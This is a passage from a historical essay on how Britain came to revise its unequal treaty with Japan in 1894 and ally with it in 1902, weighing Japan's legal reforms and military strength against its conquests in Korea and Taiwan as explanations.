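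This impressed Maurice de Bunsen, who was running the British legation in Tokyo. On 12 January 1894 he telegraphed that, unless Britain meant to postpone revision indefinitely, it would gain greatly by negotiating with the present government, which was "strong and friendly". The next day Francis Bertie, an assistant undersecretary at the Foreign Office, warned that if Britain refused, the Japanese government might encourage an anti-English movement, or party politics might drive it to repudiate the old treaty and leave Britain with no trade advantages. Britain lacked the forces in the region to enforce its rights. Japan had a navy nearly as strong as China's, coastal defences close to completion and 70,000 well-drilled troops. Britain, Japan and China also all wanted to keep Russia out of Korea. Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, agreed with Bertie.

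Repudiation was a real possibility, though when Japanese officials discussed it in the late 1880s, most rejected it because it might give Britain a reason for war. The British also had to consider that such a war would be expensive and unpopular in Parliament, and that Japan would be much harder to beat than in the 1860s.

The passage Yu Suzuki quotes from Bertie's memorandum is about trade, military strength and Russia. It does not mention Japan's legal codes or courts, and it mentions Korea only as a place to keep out of Russian hands. Bertie may have taken the legal reforms for granted, since he was deciding whether to open talks and not whether Japan was civilized. He also gives Japan no credit there for how it had treated the Ryukyus or Korea, though he could have done so in an internal memorandum if he had thought that conduct was a reason to trust Japan.

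Strength and a common enemy cannot fully explain Britain's concession either. By Bertie's own account, China had the larger navy and the same interest in stopping Russia, and British officials still considered it the most influential country in the region. Yet Britain kept its courts in China until 1943. Japan had made legal reforms that China lacked, and its parliament might force the government to renounce the treaty. The reforms probably made the concession defensible in London, and the risk that Britain would lose everything under the treaty made it urgent.

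### The order of events in 1894

Japan was moving towards war in Korea while Aoki was finishing the treaty in London. A rebellion had broken out in southern Korea, and the Korean court had asked China for troops. Japan sent its own, initially about 4,000 compared with China's 1,500, and then refused to withdraw them until Korea accepted reforms. The table lists the two sets of events side by side.

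| Date | Treaty revision | Korea and the war with China |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 1894 | Bertie recommends negotiating | – |
| 31 May | Japan tells its ministers in Washington, Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg to open talks | – |
| 11 June | – | A Japanese brigade arrives in Korea |
| 14 July | Britain puts off signing because of a report from Korea | – |
| 16 July | Britain and Japan sign | – |
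| 17 July | Britain ratifies | – |
| 20 July | – | Japan gives Korea an ultimatum |
| 23 July | – | Japanese troops storm the palace in Seoul |
| 25 July | – | Fighting with China begins at sea |
| 1 August | – | Both sides declare war |
| 24–25 August | Japan ratifies; the two governments exchange ratifications | – |
| 15–17 September | – | Japan wins at Pyongyang and in the Yellow Sea |
| 21 November | – | Japan captures Port Arthur |
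| 17 April 1895 | – | China cedes Taiwan |

Britain signed the treaty nine days before the fighting began and nine months before China ceded Taiwan. These dates rule out the simplest form of the demonstration argument, in which Japan proved itself by winning and ruling a colony and received equal treatment as a result.

They do not rule out every form of it. Japan's actions in Taiwan, Korea and the Ryukyus in the 1870s may already have marked it as belonging with the civilized powers. Then the treaty would still have followed domination, though of an earlier and smaller kind.

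The long delay is one problem for this reply. The last of these actions came in 1879, but in 1882 the Western powers still stood together against Japan in Tokyo, and they kept their courts for many years after that. If subduing its neighbours improved Japan's standing with them, the effect was very slow. Japan's codes, constitution, navy and army changed a great deal between 1882 and 1894, so these changes are more likely to have changed British minds.

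Japan also nearly lost the treaty in July 1894 because of its conduct in Korea. When Aoki went to the Foreign Office on 14 July to sign the final draft, officials told him they could not go ahead. The British representative in Seoul had reported that Japan's minister there, Ōtori Keisuke, had asked the Korean government to dismiss a British naval adviser, Lieutenant Callwell. Mutsu Munemitsu, Japan's foreign minister, replied at once that Ōtori denied it, and Britain signed two days later.

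Yu Suzuki found that Britain handled the treaty and the Korean crisis as separate matters, while Japan saw them as linked. Throughout July, Japan assured London that it would limit its operations in Korea and not interfere with British trade on the China coast. Its leaders evidently thought that too much aggression could lose them the treaty, which makes it unlikely that they expected aggression to win it.

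Britain objected to a slight against a British adviser and worried about trade and about giving Russia an opening, but it was not trying to protect Korea. When Japan demanded in early July that it and China jointly supervise reforms in Korea, with equal political and economic opportunities there for both, the Foreign Office called this "a reasonable proposal, which China should accept". On 30 July Rosebery, by now prime minister, argued against using force to restrain Japan because this would alienate a power that was "a bulwark against Russia". These papers support part of Shogo Suzuki's theory. They show that British ministers did not think coercing Korea disqualified Japan from equal treatment, but they do not show that ministers thought it helped Japan qualify.

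The treaty may also have helped to bring about the war. Paine argues that Japan could not risk military action abroad until it had finished the talks with Britain. Afterwards it had only a short time to act in Korea before Russia completed its railway to the Pacific. Japan's ultimatum to Korea came four days after the signing, which is consistent with this argument. However, on 18 July the Korean government had rejected Japan's reforms and China had decided to send reinforcements, so Japan had other reasons to move that week. If Paine is right, progress towards equality made conquest easier, whereas the demonstration argument requires conquest to come first.

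### Ratification, and the other powers

The war does not seem to have affected whether Britain went through with the treaty. Britain ratified it on 17 July, before the fighting began. On 25 July the Japanese navy sank the *Kowshing*, a British-flagged ship carrying Chinese troops. This caused serious trouble between the two governments, but they still exchanged ratifications in Tokyo a month later.

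When Britain signed the treaty, it could not be sure that Japan would win a war with China. Vice-Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle, who commanded the British squadron in the region, predicted that China would win. British naval and military intelligence rated Japan's navy as better than China's, but its report reached the Foreign Office only on 16 July, the day of the signing. Japan won its major victories three weeks after the two countries exchanged ratifications of the treaty.

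Lai argues that the treaty remained insecure because, if Japan had lost the war or fought in a way that Europeans thought barbarous, the Western powers might have decided that it was not civilized after all and insisted on keeping their courts. This is plausible, since the courts were due to continue for another five years and Britain could have found an excuse to keep them. But the British papers described by Yu Suzuki show no sign that anyone was planning this, and defeat would not have made Japan's judges less competent.

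The war had more chance to influence the other powers. But on 31 May, before it had sent troops to Korea, Japan told its ministers to open talks with the United States, France, Germany and Russia because the talks with Britain were going well. Paine dates the resulting treaties to between 1894 and 1897 and regards the British treaty as their precedent. This suggests that Britain's concession led to the others, since the other powers would have found it awkward to hold out once Britain had given way.

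Still, several of these governments decided while Japan was winning or after it had won. Busselle's *The United States and the Sino-Japanese War 1894-1895* describes how the US government first pressed Japan to leave Korea, then expected a stalemate when war broke out. Japan's victories made President Cleveland and his advisers reassess the country, which may have made a treaty easier for them to accept.

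The way Japan fought could also count against it. After Japanese troops took Port Arthur in November 1894, foreign journalists reported that the troops had massacred people there. Lai recounts that Japan's ministers in six Western countries sent alarmed telegrams home and that the government bribed newspapers to limit the damage. Ariga Nagao, a legal adviser with the Japanese army, later admitted that there had been perhaps two thousand bodies in the streets, about five hundred of them noncombatants. Japan was fighting partly in front of a Western audience, as Shogo Suzuki argues, but Britain had already ratified its treaty with Japan by then.

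Some accounts get the order of these events wrong. *The Anglo Japanese Treaty*, an article in a Utah newspaper from the time of the war, says the revision came "following the announcement" of Japan's victories over China. The writer may have learned of them in that order, as Japan did not publish the treaty until 27 August. In *British Extraterritoriality in Korea, 1884-1910*, a review of Roberts's book on the British courts there, Kimura recalls that Japanese high-school history similarly presents Japan as recovering its sovereignty through two glorious victories, over China and then Russia. The British courts in Japan closed in 1899, five years before the war with Russia began, under a treaty that Britain had signed before the war with China.

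## Taiwan as a display of colonial competence

Japan first tried to seize part of Taiwan in 1874, twenty years before its treaty with Britain. It ruled the whole island from 1895, and Western journalists and colonial experts wrote about its rule. If governing a colony well raised Japan's standing with the Western powers, we should see the effect in Taiwan.

### The shipwreck and the claim to ungoverned land

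In December 1871 a ship from the Ryukyu Kingdom ran aground near the southern tip of Taiwan. Paiwan people, one of the island's indigenous groups, killed 54 of the survivors. The Qing dynasty ruled China and governed the western side of Taiwan. *From Wet Diplomacy to Scorched Earth* (Barclay, 2017) explains that the Qing had so little presence around the southern tip that it was hard even to recover the remains.

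The Qing had long accepted this limit. *Producing Colonial Difference at High Elevation* (Roy, 2021) describes a boundary that officials set up along the foothills in the early 1700s to keep Chinese farmers off indigenous land. The people beyond it, whom officials called "raw savages", paid no taxes and owed no military service.

Charles LeGendre, a former American consul in the Chinese port of Xiamen, knew southern Taiwan because he had negotiated with its people after they killed some shipwrecked Americans. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time* (2016), he then became a political adviser in Japan and encouraged it to colonize Taiwan's indigenous areas, arguing that they belonged to no country.

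LeGendre reasoned that if China owned the land, it had a duty to punish the killers. If China disclaimed that duty, it was admitting that it did not govern the land, and European ideas of sovereignty then left the land open to any state that would govern it. Eskildsen, in *Suitable Ships and the Hard Work of Imperialism*, describes the memoranda that LeGendre wrote from late 1872 for Japan's foreign minister, Soejima Taneomi. LeGendre predicted that China would claim the territory, deny responsibility for the killings and end up at war with Japan.

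He suggested first asking China to cede the island, partly on the grounds that Japan would spend the time and money needed to develop and educate its inhabitants. He did not expect this to work, and most of the memorandum is about blockades, ports and where to station 8,000 troops. In a later memorandum, he proposed using the killings as a pretext to annex Taiwan and the Pescadores, and recommended occupying Korea too. He thought the Western powers would stay out because Britain and Russia would each rather see Japan in Taiwan than a rival.

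This alarmed the Japanese cabinet. When Soejima went to Beijing in 1873, it ordered him to pursue only the state's duty to its murdered people and to leave the larger plans alone. Even claiming the murdered Ryukyuans as Japan's people was bold, given the Ryukyus' ties to China. He returned with spoken assurances from Qing officials, which Japan treated as permission to land troops.

### How the expedition went

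By early April 1874 Harry Parkes, the British minister in Tokyo, had worked out that Japan meant to colonize part of Taiwan and that punishing the killers was a pretext. He told the Japanese government that all British subjects would have to leave the expedition if China regarded it as hostile. John Bingham, the American minister, refused to let American ships or citizens take part until Japan had China's written consent.

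Both were protecting their own countries' interests in China, not the Paiwan. China's own unequal treaties gave Westerners there extraterritorial protection, which those who helped Japan fight China could lose. Parkes was also concerned about British trade. Their protests led the cabinet to postpone the expedition on 19 April, but its commander, Saigō Tsugumichi, sent part of the force from Nagasaki before the government could recall it. The government then let the rest go ahead.

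Samurai Archives' *Taiwan Expedition of 1874* puts the Japanese force at 3,600 men. They landed in early May, fought a few short battles and occupied the area for about six months. By October malaria had incapacitated them, and the navy relied on commercial vessels to bring in replacements and medicine because it had too few ships of its own.

If Japan wanted to show Westerners that it could run an overseas campaign, it did a poor job. British and American captains effectively commanded nearly all its ships and saw the problems for themselves. One of them, Albert Brown, reported that the rigging of the *Hokkai-maru* was falling off the mastheads and he had found an officer in the saloon entertaining "a lot of singing girls".

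Ōkubo Toshimichi, one of the most powerful men in the Japanese government, went to Beijing to negotiate. In October 1874 China agreed to pay 500,000 taels of silver and accepted that Japan had acted to protect its subjects, and Japan withdrew its troops. Eskildsen, in *Whither East Asia?*, rejects some accounts' claim that China thereby recognized the Ryukyus as Japanese, because both the Qing and the Ryukyuan monarchy went on disputing Japan's claim to the islands for many years.

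Japan had claimed that land without a government was open to others, and China responded by trying to govern Taiwan's highlands. In the years that followed, Qing officials adopted a policy called "open the mountains, pacify the savages" and sent troops and militia there. According to Roy, they burned villages that resisted.

### What Japan intended in 1874

Eskildsen coined the term "mimetic imperialism" for this episode in a 2002 article. He meant that Japan was imitating Western empire abroad while still imitating Western institutions at home. His later book, *Transforming Empire in Japan and East Asia* (2019), examines the accompanying justification that a state must bring civilization and political authority to any territory it claims.

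His evidence that some Japanese officials planned a colony is strong because it comes from working papers not written for the public, and it shows that historians were wrong to see the expedition as simply a punishment. In March 1874 Kabayama Sukenori, an army officer exploring the coast, wrote in his diary about plans for "colonial reclamation" in the north-east. In May Douglas Cassel, an American naval officer advising the expedition, complained that he had no suitable ship for landing troops and supplies on the east coast, where he was supposed to help set up a colony. In June Saigō wrote home for permission to colonize the indigenous territories. The expedition had also brought seeds of European trees for future plantations (Taipei Times, 2026).

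The evidence is weaker on what the government as a whole wanted. The cabinet restrained Soejima, tried to postpone the expedition and then dropped the plan for colonies. So some officials and foreign advisers wanted colonies, but their superiors would pursue them only if this did not lead to war with China.

It is also unclear how much these men hoped to raise Japan's rank in Western eyes. LeGendre argued for annexation mainly on security grounds, warning that Russia might encourage Prussia to seize Taiwan. "Imitation" fits the methods well, though it may understate American involvement, since one American drafted the plan and another drew the landing chart. But the use of Western methods doesn't show whom these men wanted to impress.

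Much of the civilizing imagery was made for people in Japan. *Transplanting the Flower of Civilization* (2012) describes an orphaned indigenous girl whom Japanese troops captured and tried to assimilate, and who appeared in Japanese newspapers, woodblock prints and illustrated books. This supports part of Shogo Suzuki's theory, because it shows Japanese people casting themselves as civilizers very early. But the Japanese readers who saw this imagery had no say in whether Britain kept its consular courts in Japan.

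### Victory over China and the loss of Liaodong

Japan got Taiwan by defeating China. In the Treaty of Shimonoseki, signed on 17 April 1895, China ceded the island, the Pescadores and the Liaodong peninsula, which includes the harbour of Port Arthur. Six days later Russia, France and Germany advised Japan to give Liaodong back.

Russia joined this Triple Intervention because it wanted an ice-free port, and France because it was allied with Russia and did not want to be isolated. Germany hoped to turn Russia's attention away from Europe and to win support for its own claims in China. Together they had 38 warships in East Asia with a total displacement of 95,000 tons, while the whole Japanese navy had 31 with 57,000. Japan asked Britain and the United States for help and got none. On 5 May it gave way in return for another 30 million taels from China. Russia leased the same peninsula in 1898.

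Many Japanese understandably concluded that the powers would never treat them as equals. But great powers also forced one another to give up gains, as Britain and Austria-Hungary did in 1878, when they made Russia surrender much of what it had won from the Ottoman Empire. Russia, however, took part in the congress that revised its gains, whereas Japan in 1895 had to accept the advice of three governments. Japan could win territory in a war by then, but the other powers did not yet feel they had to consult it.

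Japan's legal status was nevertheless improving. The governments that took Liaodong from Japan, denying it a harbour that Russia wanted, agreed in the same years to let Japanese judges try their citizens.

When Russia, Germany and France intervened in 1895, they let Japan keep Taiwan but made it return Liaodong, whose position next to Manchuria and Korea concerned Russia. Japan had not yet begun to govern Taiwan, so their decision was not a judgment of its fitness to rule.

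### Conquest and rule

Many people in Taiwan did not accept the transfer. Local officials and gentry proclaimed a republic in May 1895, and Japanese troops took until October to reach Tainan, the main city in the south. Kabayama, who had explored the coast for a colony in 1874, became the first governor-general.

Guerrilla fighting went on in the lowlands for years. The Japanese parliament could not decide whether Japan's constitution applied to Taiwan, so it kept renewing temporary powers that let the governor-general make law by decree. In 1898 he used these powers to issue a decree allowing the execution of people whom the authorities labelled "bandits". Gotō Shinpei, the head of the civil administration, estimated that nearly 12,000 "bandits" were killed between 1898 and 1902 (cited in Hennessey 2020, *Contextualizing Colonial Connections*). The 1905 census counted roughly three million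 people, so this was about one in every 250 inhabitants. The estimate leaves out everyone who died in the war of 1895 and the two years after it. It also comes from the man in charge, whose officials decided who counted as a bandit.

Subsidies to Taiwan had also drained Tokyo's finances so badly by 1898 that some officials suggested selling the island to a Western power, according to *Imperial Gateway*, a study of Taiwan's role in Japan's southward expansion.

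The colonial government raised some of its money from camphor, which comes from the wood of a tree that grew in the mountain forests. Manufacturers used it in early plastics, photographic film and smokeless gunpowder. On 31 October 1895 the government declared that all forest land without a certificate of ownership belonged to the state. Hardly any indigenous community could have had such a certificate. The government sold logging permits, and from 1899 a state monopoly bought all the camphor. By the early 1900s only a handful of Japanese companies could get the permits.

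At first the Japanese tried to win over indigenous leaders. Officials held feasts, gave presents and promised benevolent rule, but they also made threats. In 1896 they opened frontier offices modelled on ones the Qing had set up ten years earlier. But as loggers moved in, attacks on them and on other lowlanders increased. According to figures Roy takes from colonial sources, indigenous attackers killed 63 people in 1896, 151 in 1897 and 557 in 1898. Officials recorded these deaths under a word meaning "damage caused by savages" and ignored the attackers' reasons. When one member of a community attacked someone or destroyed camphor equipment, the authorities could punish the whole community, at this stage usually by cutting off trade and gifts.

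The Japanese later used more force. The Qing had posted militia along the edge of the highlands, and the Japanese turned this cordon into a guard line, a cleared trail with armed bunkers and guard posts. According to Barclay, government forces extended the line and moved it inward from 1903 to 1915, enclosing the settlements of northern Taiwan. By 1915 the indigenous peoples had lost their weapons and much of their land.

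This did not end the resistance. In October 1930 some 300 indigenous men killed 134 Japanese at Wushe, in the central mountains. Over the following months soldiers and police, using aircraft and hired local fighters, killed about 1,000 men, women and children.

Much of what Western visitors might have taken for modern colonial administration was therefore Chinese in origin, including the frontier offices and the guard line. Japan backed them with more money, soldiers and patience. The Qing had tried to subdue the camphor districts inland from Taipei but gave up in 1892, and the Japanese subdued them almost twenty years later.

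### Takekoshi's book and its readers

The best-known account of Japanese rule in Taiwan is by Takekoshi Yosaburō, a popular historian and liberal member of parliament who had studied under Fukuzawa. He visited the island in 1904 and 1905 at the invitation of the government-general, which gave him a part-time job, according to its files. His book appeared in Japanese in September 1905, with a preface by Gotō.

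Takekoshi wrote the book mainly to win a political argument in Japan. Gotō wanted parliament to make Taiwan a permanent colony outside the constitution, while the leaders of Takekoshi's party wanted to bring it under Japanese law. Takekoshi sided with Gotō and warned that equal rights would make it "impossible to discriminate between the ruling and the conquered races". The book had little effect in Japan, because riots over the peace treaty with Russia broke out that month and the government later fell.

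George Braithwaite, a Quaker missionary, translated Takekoshi's book, and a London publisher issued it in 1907 as *Japanese Rule in Formosa* (Formosa was the usual Western name for Taiwan). Hennessey found that the English version leaves out the first chapter and about half of the second, including a claim that the Japanese are biologically better colonizers than white people. That cut is easy to understand, but he sees no clear reason for the others, since equally boastful passages stayed in. He infers that the translation was hasty and that Takekoshi had not written for Western readers.

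Takekoshi cared about Western opinion. He named the French statesman Gabriel Hanotaux as a sceptic whom Japan had to prove wrong, and boasted that its colonial policy had passed through a French stage and "entered the English era". But he never argued that Japan was in Taiwan to uplift its people, which complicates the idea that the book was a performance for Europe. He said Japan had to think of its 45 million sons and daughters before the island's 104,000 "savages", and could not wait a century for them to change. He proposed hiring private companies to remove them from their land.

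Western reviewers mostly liked the book. The *Spectator*, a British weekly, called Japanese rule a success, noting that Taiwan now paid its own way. It objected to the plan for private companies, which it feared might lead to something "unpleasantly like extermination", but it trusted the governor-general to avoid that. Alleyne Ireland, who had toured Asia's tropical colonies for the University of Chicago, wrote in the *American Historical Review* that Japan had handled opium in Taiwan better than any other great power with possessions in the region. The political scientist Henry Jones Ford thought Japan had chosen a better way to rule a colony than the United States had.

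These reviewers had almost no way to check what they read. Few books on Taiwan existed in Western languages, and the *Geographical Journal* praised Takekoshi for his access to official information. Ford mistook Takekoshi's proposals for the Japanese government's settled policy. Several reviewers noticed the patriotic bias, and Ireland complained of "special pleading", but none seriously questioned the facts. They were also sympathetic, since Ireland and some of the others wanted their own countries to run colonies much as Takekoshi recommended. Their praise is poor evidence of what life in Taiwan was like, but it suggests that Western experts looked for a balanced budget, sound administration and order in a colony.

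### Did governments act on the praise?

Britain agreed in 1894 to close its courts in Japan and allied with Japan in January 1902, both well before this praise appeared. The admiring newspaper articles that Hennessey describes date from September 1904 onwards. Britain renewed the alliance in August 1905, a month before Takekoshi's book came out even in Japanese. Japan gained tariff autonomy later, but on the timetable set by the 1894 treaty.

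Western readers had a less flattering picture of Taiwan before 1902. The *New York Times* had reported at length on the guerrilla war, and Gotō's count of "bandits" killed runs up to the year of the alliance. The published praise came too late to have helped bring about the alliance, but Taiwan could still have contributed, since British officials might have formed a good opinion of the island from consuls' reports.

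The praise may have been a result of Japan's military success. In October 1904, while Japan was winning battles against Russia, an admirer of its work in Taiwan remarked in the *New York Times* that the war had been so impressive that people were apt to overlook that work.

The clearest official response came from the United States, which had to decide what to do about opium in the Philippines. An American delegation studied Japan's opium monopoly in Taiwan, along with the methods of other colonies in the region. The Americans evidently thought Japan worth learning from, a notable form of respect at a time when many of them considered Asians unfit to govern themselves. But this did not commit the United States to respecting any Japanese interest, and in 1924 the country barred Japanese immigrants.

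Takekoshi tried to turn goodwill into an agreement. At a conference of parliamentarians in London in 1906, he promoted an understanding between France and Japan to develop China. A French diplomatic journal reported his efforts in detail. It accepted Japan as another empire, saying that France could hardly condemn the dream of a "greater Japan" when so many French people wanted a greater France. But it also pointed out that he had said nothing about economic interests, which it thought all such agreements depended on.

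## Why Britain made an alliance with Japan in 1902

Japan already had the kind of agreement with Britain that Takekoshi wanted with France. On 30 January 1902 Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, and Hayashi Tadasu, Japan's minister in London, signed an alliance that bound each country to fight for the other in certain circumstances. Hargreaves, in *The Anglo-Japanese Alliance 1902-1952*, notes that no British government had previously admitted to needing a peacetime military alliance, and that no European power had made a similar one with an Asian power. He thinks historians have made too much of both points. Still, Britain had closed its consular courts in Japan only two and a half years earlier.

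### The treaty, article by article

The official British text of the alliance, *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan relative to China and Corea* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1902), has a preamble and six articles.

| Part | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Preamble | They want peace and the status quo in East Asia, the independence and territorial integrity of China and Korea, and equal commercial opportunity there for all nations |
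| Article I | They disclaim aggressive aims in China and Korea. Each may take "indispensable" measures to protect its special interests there, against another power or against local disturbances |
| Article II | If one goes to war with another power over those interests, its ally stays neutral and tries to keep others out |
| Article III | If a further power joins the enemy, the ally enters the war, and the two make peace together |
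| Article IV | Neither makes an arrangement with another power that harms those interests without consulting its ally |
| Article V | If either thinks the interests are in danger, the two governments inform each other fully and frankly |
| Article VI | The treaty lasts five years, and after that until a year after either side gives notice. It continues through any war an ally is fighting when it would expire |

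(The transcription in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement of Alliance of 1902* (1902) has "either" for "neither" in Article IV, which reverses the promise.)

The duties in Articles II to V were the same for both sides. If Japan fought Russia alone over Korea, Britain only had to stay neutral and try to keep other powers out. If a second power joined Russia, most likely its ally France, Britain had to fight. Earl Spencer, an opposition peer, asked why Britain should help Japan against two powers but not against one very strong one. According to the parliamentary record in Hansard (1902), Lansdowne replied that Japan had a strong navy and army and could expect to hold its own against any single opponent. Britain now assumed that Japan could fight a European empire, whereas the treaties of 1858 had treated Japan as a country whose courts foreigners could not trust.

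Japan's equality did not extend much beyond the alliance. The 1894 treaty still capped Japan's duties on the main British exports. In March 1902 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, told a member of parliament that the agreement did not allow Japanese subjects to settle and trade in the Australian colonies (Hansard 1902).

The treaty protected Korea less than the preamble suggests. Article I said that Japan was interested in Korea "in a peculiar degree politically as well as commercially and industrially", and let it intervene if disturbances there endangered Japanese lives or property. With so many Japanese traders and settlers in Korea, almost any serious unrest might qualify. Lord Cranborne, a junior foreign minister, told the Commons that nothing in the agreement stopped either power from acting on its own judgment, although Article V required it to communicate with its ally. Britain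 affirmed Korea's independence while accepting in advance that Japan might send troops there. The two governments replaced these terms with the *Agreement of Alliance of 1905* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1905).

### Britain's first choice was Germany

At first, few people in the British government wanted Japan as an ally. Sugawara (2014), in *A Matter of Imperial Defence*, studies the decision through the papers of Arthur Balfour, leader of the House of Commons and nephew of the prime minister, Lord Salisbury. Balfour thought Britain needed a strong ally and preferred Germany.

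In October 1900 Britain and Germany agreed to keep China open to trade and its territory intact. The following January, *The Times* revealed that Russia was trying to get China to accept terms that would make Manchuria a virtual Russian protectorate. Japan was alarmed enough to consider offering China naval help. Lansdowne thought this went too far and hoped to act with Germany instead. But on 15 March 1901 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told his parliament that the fate of Manchuria was a matter of "absolute indifference" to Germany.

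Britain was also fighting an expensive war against the Boer republics in South Africa. Francis Bertie, the Foreign Office official who had pressed for treaty talks with Japan in 1894, now argued for an alliance. In June 1901 he proposed that Britain and Japan help each other resist foreign powers in Korea and the Yangtze valley, the centre of British trade in China. In July he added that naval cooperation with Japan could preserve the status quo in East Asia without further burdening the budget.

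### The naval argument

The Earl of Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, set out the strategic case for the alliance in a memorandum of 4 September 1901. If Britain fought France and Russia, the main battles would be in the Channel and the Mediterranean. Any battleship in Chinese waters would be unavailable for those battles, but Britain could not abandon its trade with China or let Hong Kong and Singapore fall. Adding the Japanese fleet to the British squadron would give the allies superiority over France and Russia in East Asia without more British battleships there. Britain could then concentrate its navy near home.

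At about this time Britain had four battleships and 28 cruisers to cover its China, Australia, East Indies and Pacific stations. The alliance did not immediately let it withdraw ships. By March 1904, according to Hansard (1904), it had five battleships and nine cruisers in the Far East alone. But Japan and Russia had just gone to war, and Britain had reinforced the region as the crisis grew. The American naval attaché in London reported when the war began that Britain's fleets in the Mediterranean, the Channel and home waters had grown more than its forces in China, roughly as Selborne had wanted.

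The attaché's report appears in John Chapman's essay on British naval intelligence (in *On the Periphery of the Russo-Japanese War*, Nish and Chapman, 2004). Chapman also found that Lord Walter Kerr, the navy's senior professional officer, welcomed any reasonable relief for the fleet but hesitated to put much trust in the word of an "Oriental country". So there was prejudice against Japan even in the department that stood to gain most from the alliance. Kerr's doubts did not stop Selborne, who cared at least as much about staying on good terms with the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt saw the text of the alliance in advance and approved it.

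Historians have usually explained British naval policy in these years by fear of France and Russia. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* disputes this, showing that British naval intelligence had a low opinion of both fleets and was sure the Royal Navy could beat them. If so, Britain needed Japan less urgently than the memoranda imply. The argument from cost still holds, since a navy that expects to win a war may still want a cheaper way to guard distant ports. In *Anglo-Japanese Alliance* (Hotta-Lister, Nish and Steeds, 2002), the diplomatic historian Ian Nish argues that this was no "natural alliance", and that naval and military arguments eventually overcame British opposition to a change of policy.

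### Balfour's objection

Balfour made the best case against the alliance in a long memorandum to Lansdowne on 12 December 1901. He worried that some obscure quarrel between Russia and Japan over Korea would bring in France, and then Britain, which might find itself fighting for its existence all over the world. He argued that joining Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy in their Triple Alliance might also lead to war with France and Russia, but Britain would have much stronger allies and would be fighting over something that mattered more. He considered British interests in East Asia, including the preservation of Japan, important but "not vital".

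India was vital to Britain, and Balfour called its frontier the "weakest spot in the empire". He assumed that Russia would invade India in any war with Britain, whatever the war was about. The proposed treaty covered only East Asia, so Japan would have no obligation to help Britain if Russian troops came through Afghanistan.

Lansdowne replied the same day that a treaty limited to one region was less likely to drag Britain into a war than a general alliance with Germany. He also asked whether Britain would stand by while France and Russia wiped Japan out. If it would step in, it might as well say so beforehand and "get what we can out of the bargain". This is a good argument if Britain would have rescued Japan anyway, but Balfour evidently wasn't sure that it should.

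Events did more than argument to settle the matter. On 19 December Lansdowne offered a limited understanding on particular questions or regions to the German ambassador, who answered that Germany wanted all or nothing. Many Cabinet ministers that day still wanted Japan's obligations to extend to India and Siam. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the chancellor of the exchequer, doubted that the alliance was worthwhile. Balfour gave way in January but did not change his opinion. As prime minister in December 1903, he wrote that the alliance would be "absurdly one-sided" if it required Britain to help whenever Japan quarrelled with Russia.

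Some of the press shared his worry. When Henry Norman asked in the Commons whether the treaty tied British policy "hand and foot to the wheels of Japanese policy", The Spectator (1902) found the government's answer unconvincing. British critics were complaining that Japan had got the better of Britain, forty years after Japanese envoys had needed British consent to delay opening Japan's ports.

### Russia or Britain

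Japan had another possible partner. In the spring of 1901 Hayashi began sounding out Lansdowne with his government's permission, though formally he spoke only for himself. He describes the talks in his *Secret Memoirs of Count Hayashi*. The book is vivid but needs some care, because he was defending his own part in the affair and his manuscripts are sometimes inconsistent with each other.

Hayashi learned in July that Salisbury feared an agreement between Japan and Russia, and he advised Tokyo to hint at one to speed Britain up. He was then horrified to find that his government might really be pursuing one. Itō Hirobumi, the former prime minister, was travelling to St Petersburg to discuss Korea. Hayashi met him in Paris in November and showed him the telegrams about the British talks. The memoirs contain two versions of their conversation. In one, Itō says the government had not taken the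 talks with Britain seriously when he left Japan. In the other, he says senior colleagues had asked him to go on to Russia, and he had agreed without thinking much about what would come of it. In both, he is surprised by the progress in London and accepts the alliance in principle, but still goes to Russia.

Itō wanted a deal that gave Russia a free hand in Manchuria and Japan a free hand in Korea. Sergei Witte, the Russian finance minister, told him that Russia would let Japan send troops to Korea to restore order, as long as it did not keep large forces there. But Count Lamsdorff, the foreign minister, objected that Itō was asking for a virtual protectorate, from which Japan would gain everything and Russia nothing.

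Itō came away hopeful and asked Tokyo to suspend the British talks. He argued that only Japan and Russia had important interests in Korea, so Japan should settle with Russia, and that the British draft would give Britain a position in Korea that it did not have. Inoue Kaoru, who in 1887 had hoped a Europeanized Japan would win equal treaties, was suspicious too. He thought Britain would break with its usual policy only if it was in serious trouble and wanted Japan to carry some of its burdens. He was largely right, given what Selborne and Bertie were writing.

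At a council on 7 December 1901, the foreign minister, Komura Jutarō, urged Japan's elder statesmen to choose an alliance with Britain over an agreement with Russia. He argued that Russia would keep expanding, so an agreement with it would bring only a temporary peace. Britain was more interested in preserving the existing order in East Asia than in acquiring territory there, and its empire offered Japan much more trade. Siding with Russia would also require Japan to build a navy that could face Britain's, while an alliance with Britain would require it only to keep pace with Russia's. Komura expected the alliance to help Japan settle the Korean question on its own terms.

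The council chose Britain, but Itō's trip had strengthened Hayashi's bargaining position. When Hayashi returned from Paris, Bertie asked him bluntly whether Itō was negotiating with Russia and warned him that Russia would break its word. The Spectator (1902) later reported that Japan had resolved to come to terms with either Russia or England. Some of Japan's apparent interest in a deal with Russia was a bluff that Hayashi had recommended, but much of it seems to have reflected real disagreement in Tokyo that happened to be useful in London.

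### The argument over Korea

Hayashi had told Lansdowne in October that Japan's "first and last wish" was to protect its interests in Korea. The first British draft, of 6 November, promised to prevent another country from absorbing Korea but acknowledged no special Japanese rights there. Japan asked for a separate clause recognizing its right to take the steps needed to protect its interests. Hayashi called this recognition "the most important thing in the Treaty", and it took up most of the negotiations.

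On 16 December Lansdowne objected that the clause would virtually give Japan a free hand in Korea, which could cause friction with Russia and end in a general war. He suggested that Japan promise to consult Britain before acting. Hayashi refused, saying that Russia moved too suddenly for Japan to wait for an answer from London. He gave the example of Masampo, on Korea's south coast, where Russia had recently tried to lease land and Japan had stopped it by leasing the land first.

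Three days later, Hayashi sent Lansdowne a written assurance that Japan would not use its freedom in Korea for aggression. It reached him during the Cabinet meeting. Some ministers still feared the clause would look like British help for Japanese aggression against Korea. In January Lansdowne produced a new draft, which dropped the separate clause and covered each country's special interests in Article I. He told his colleagues he wanted to satisfy Japan over Korea without making the article look too one-sided. The final wording gave Japan most of what it had asked for.

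### The expedition against the Boxers

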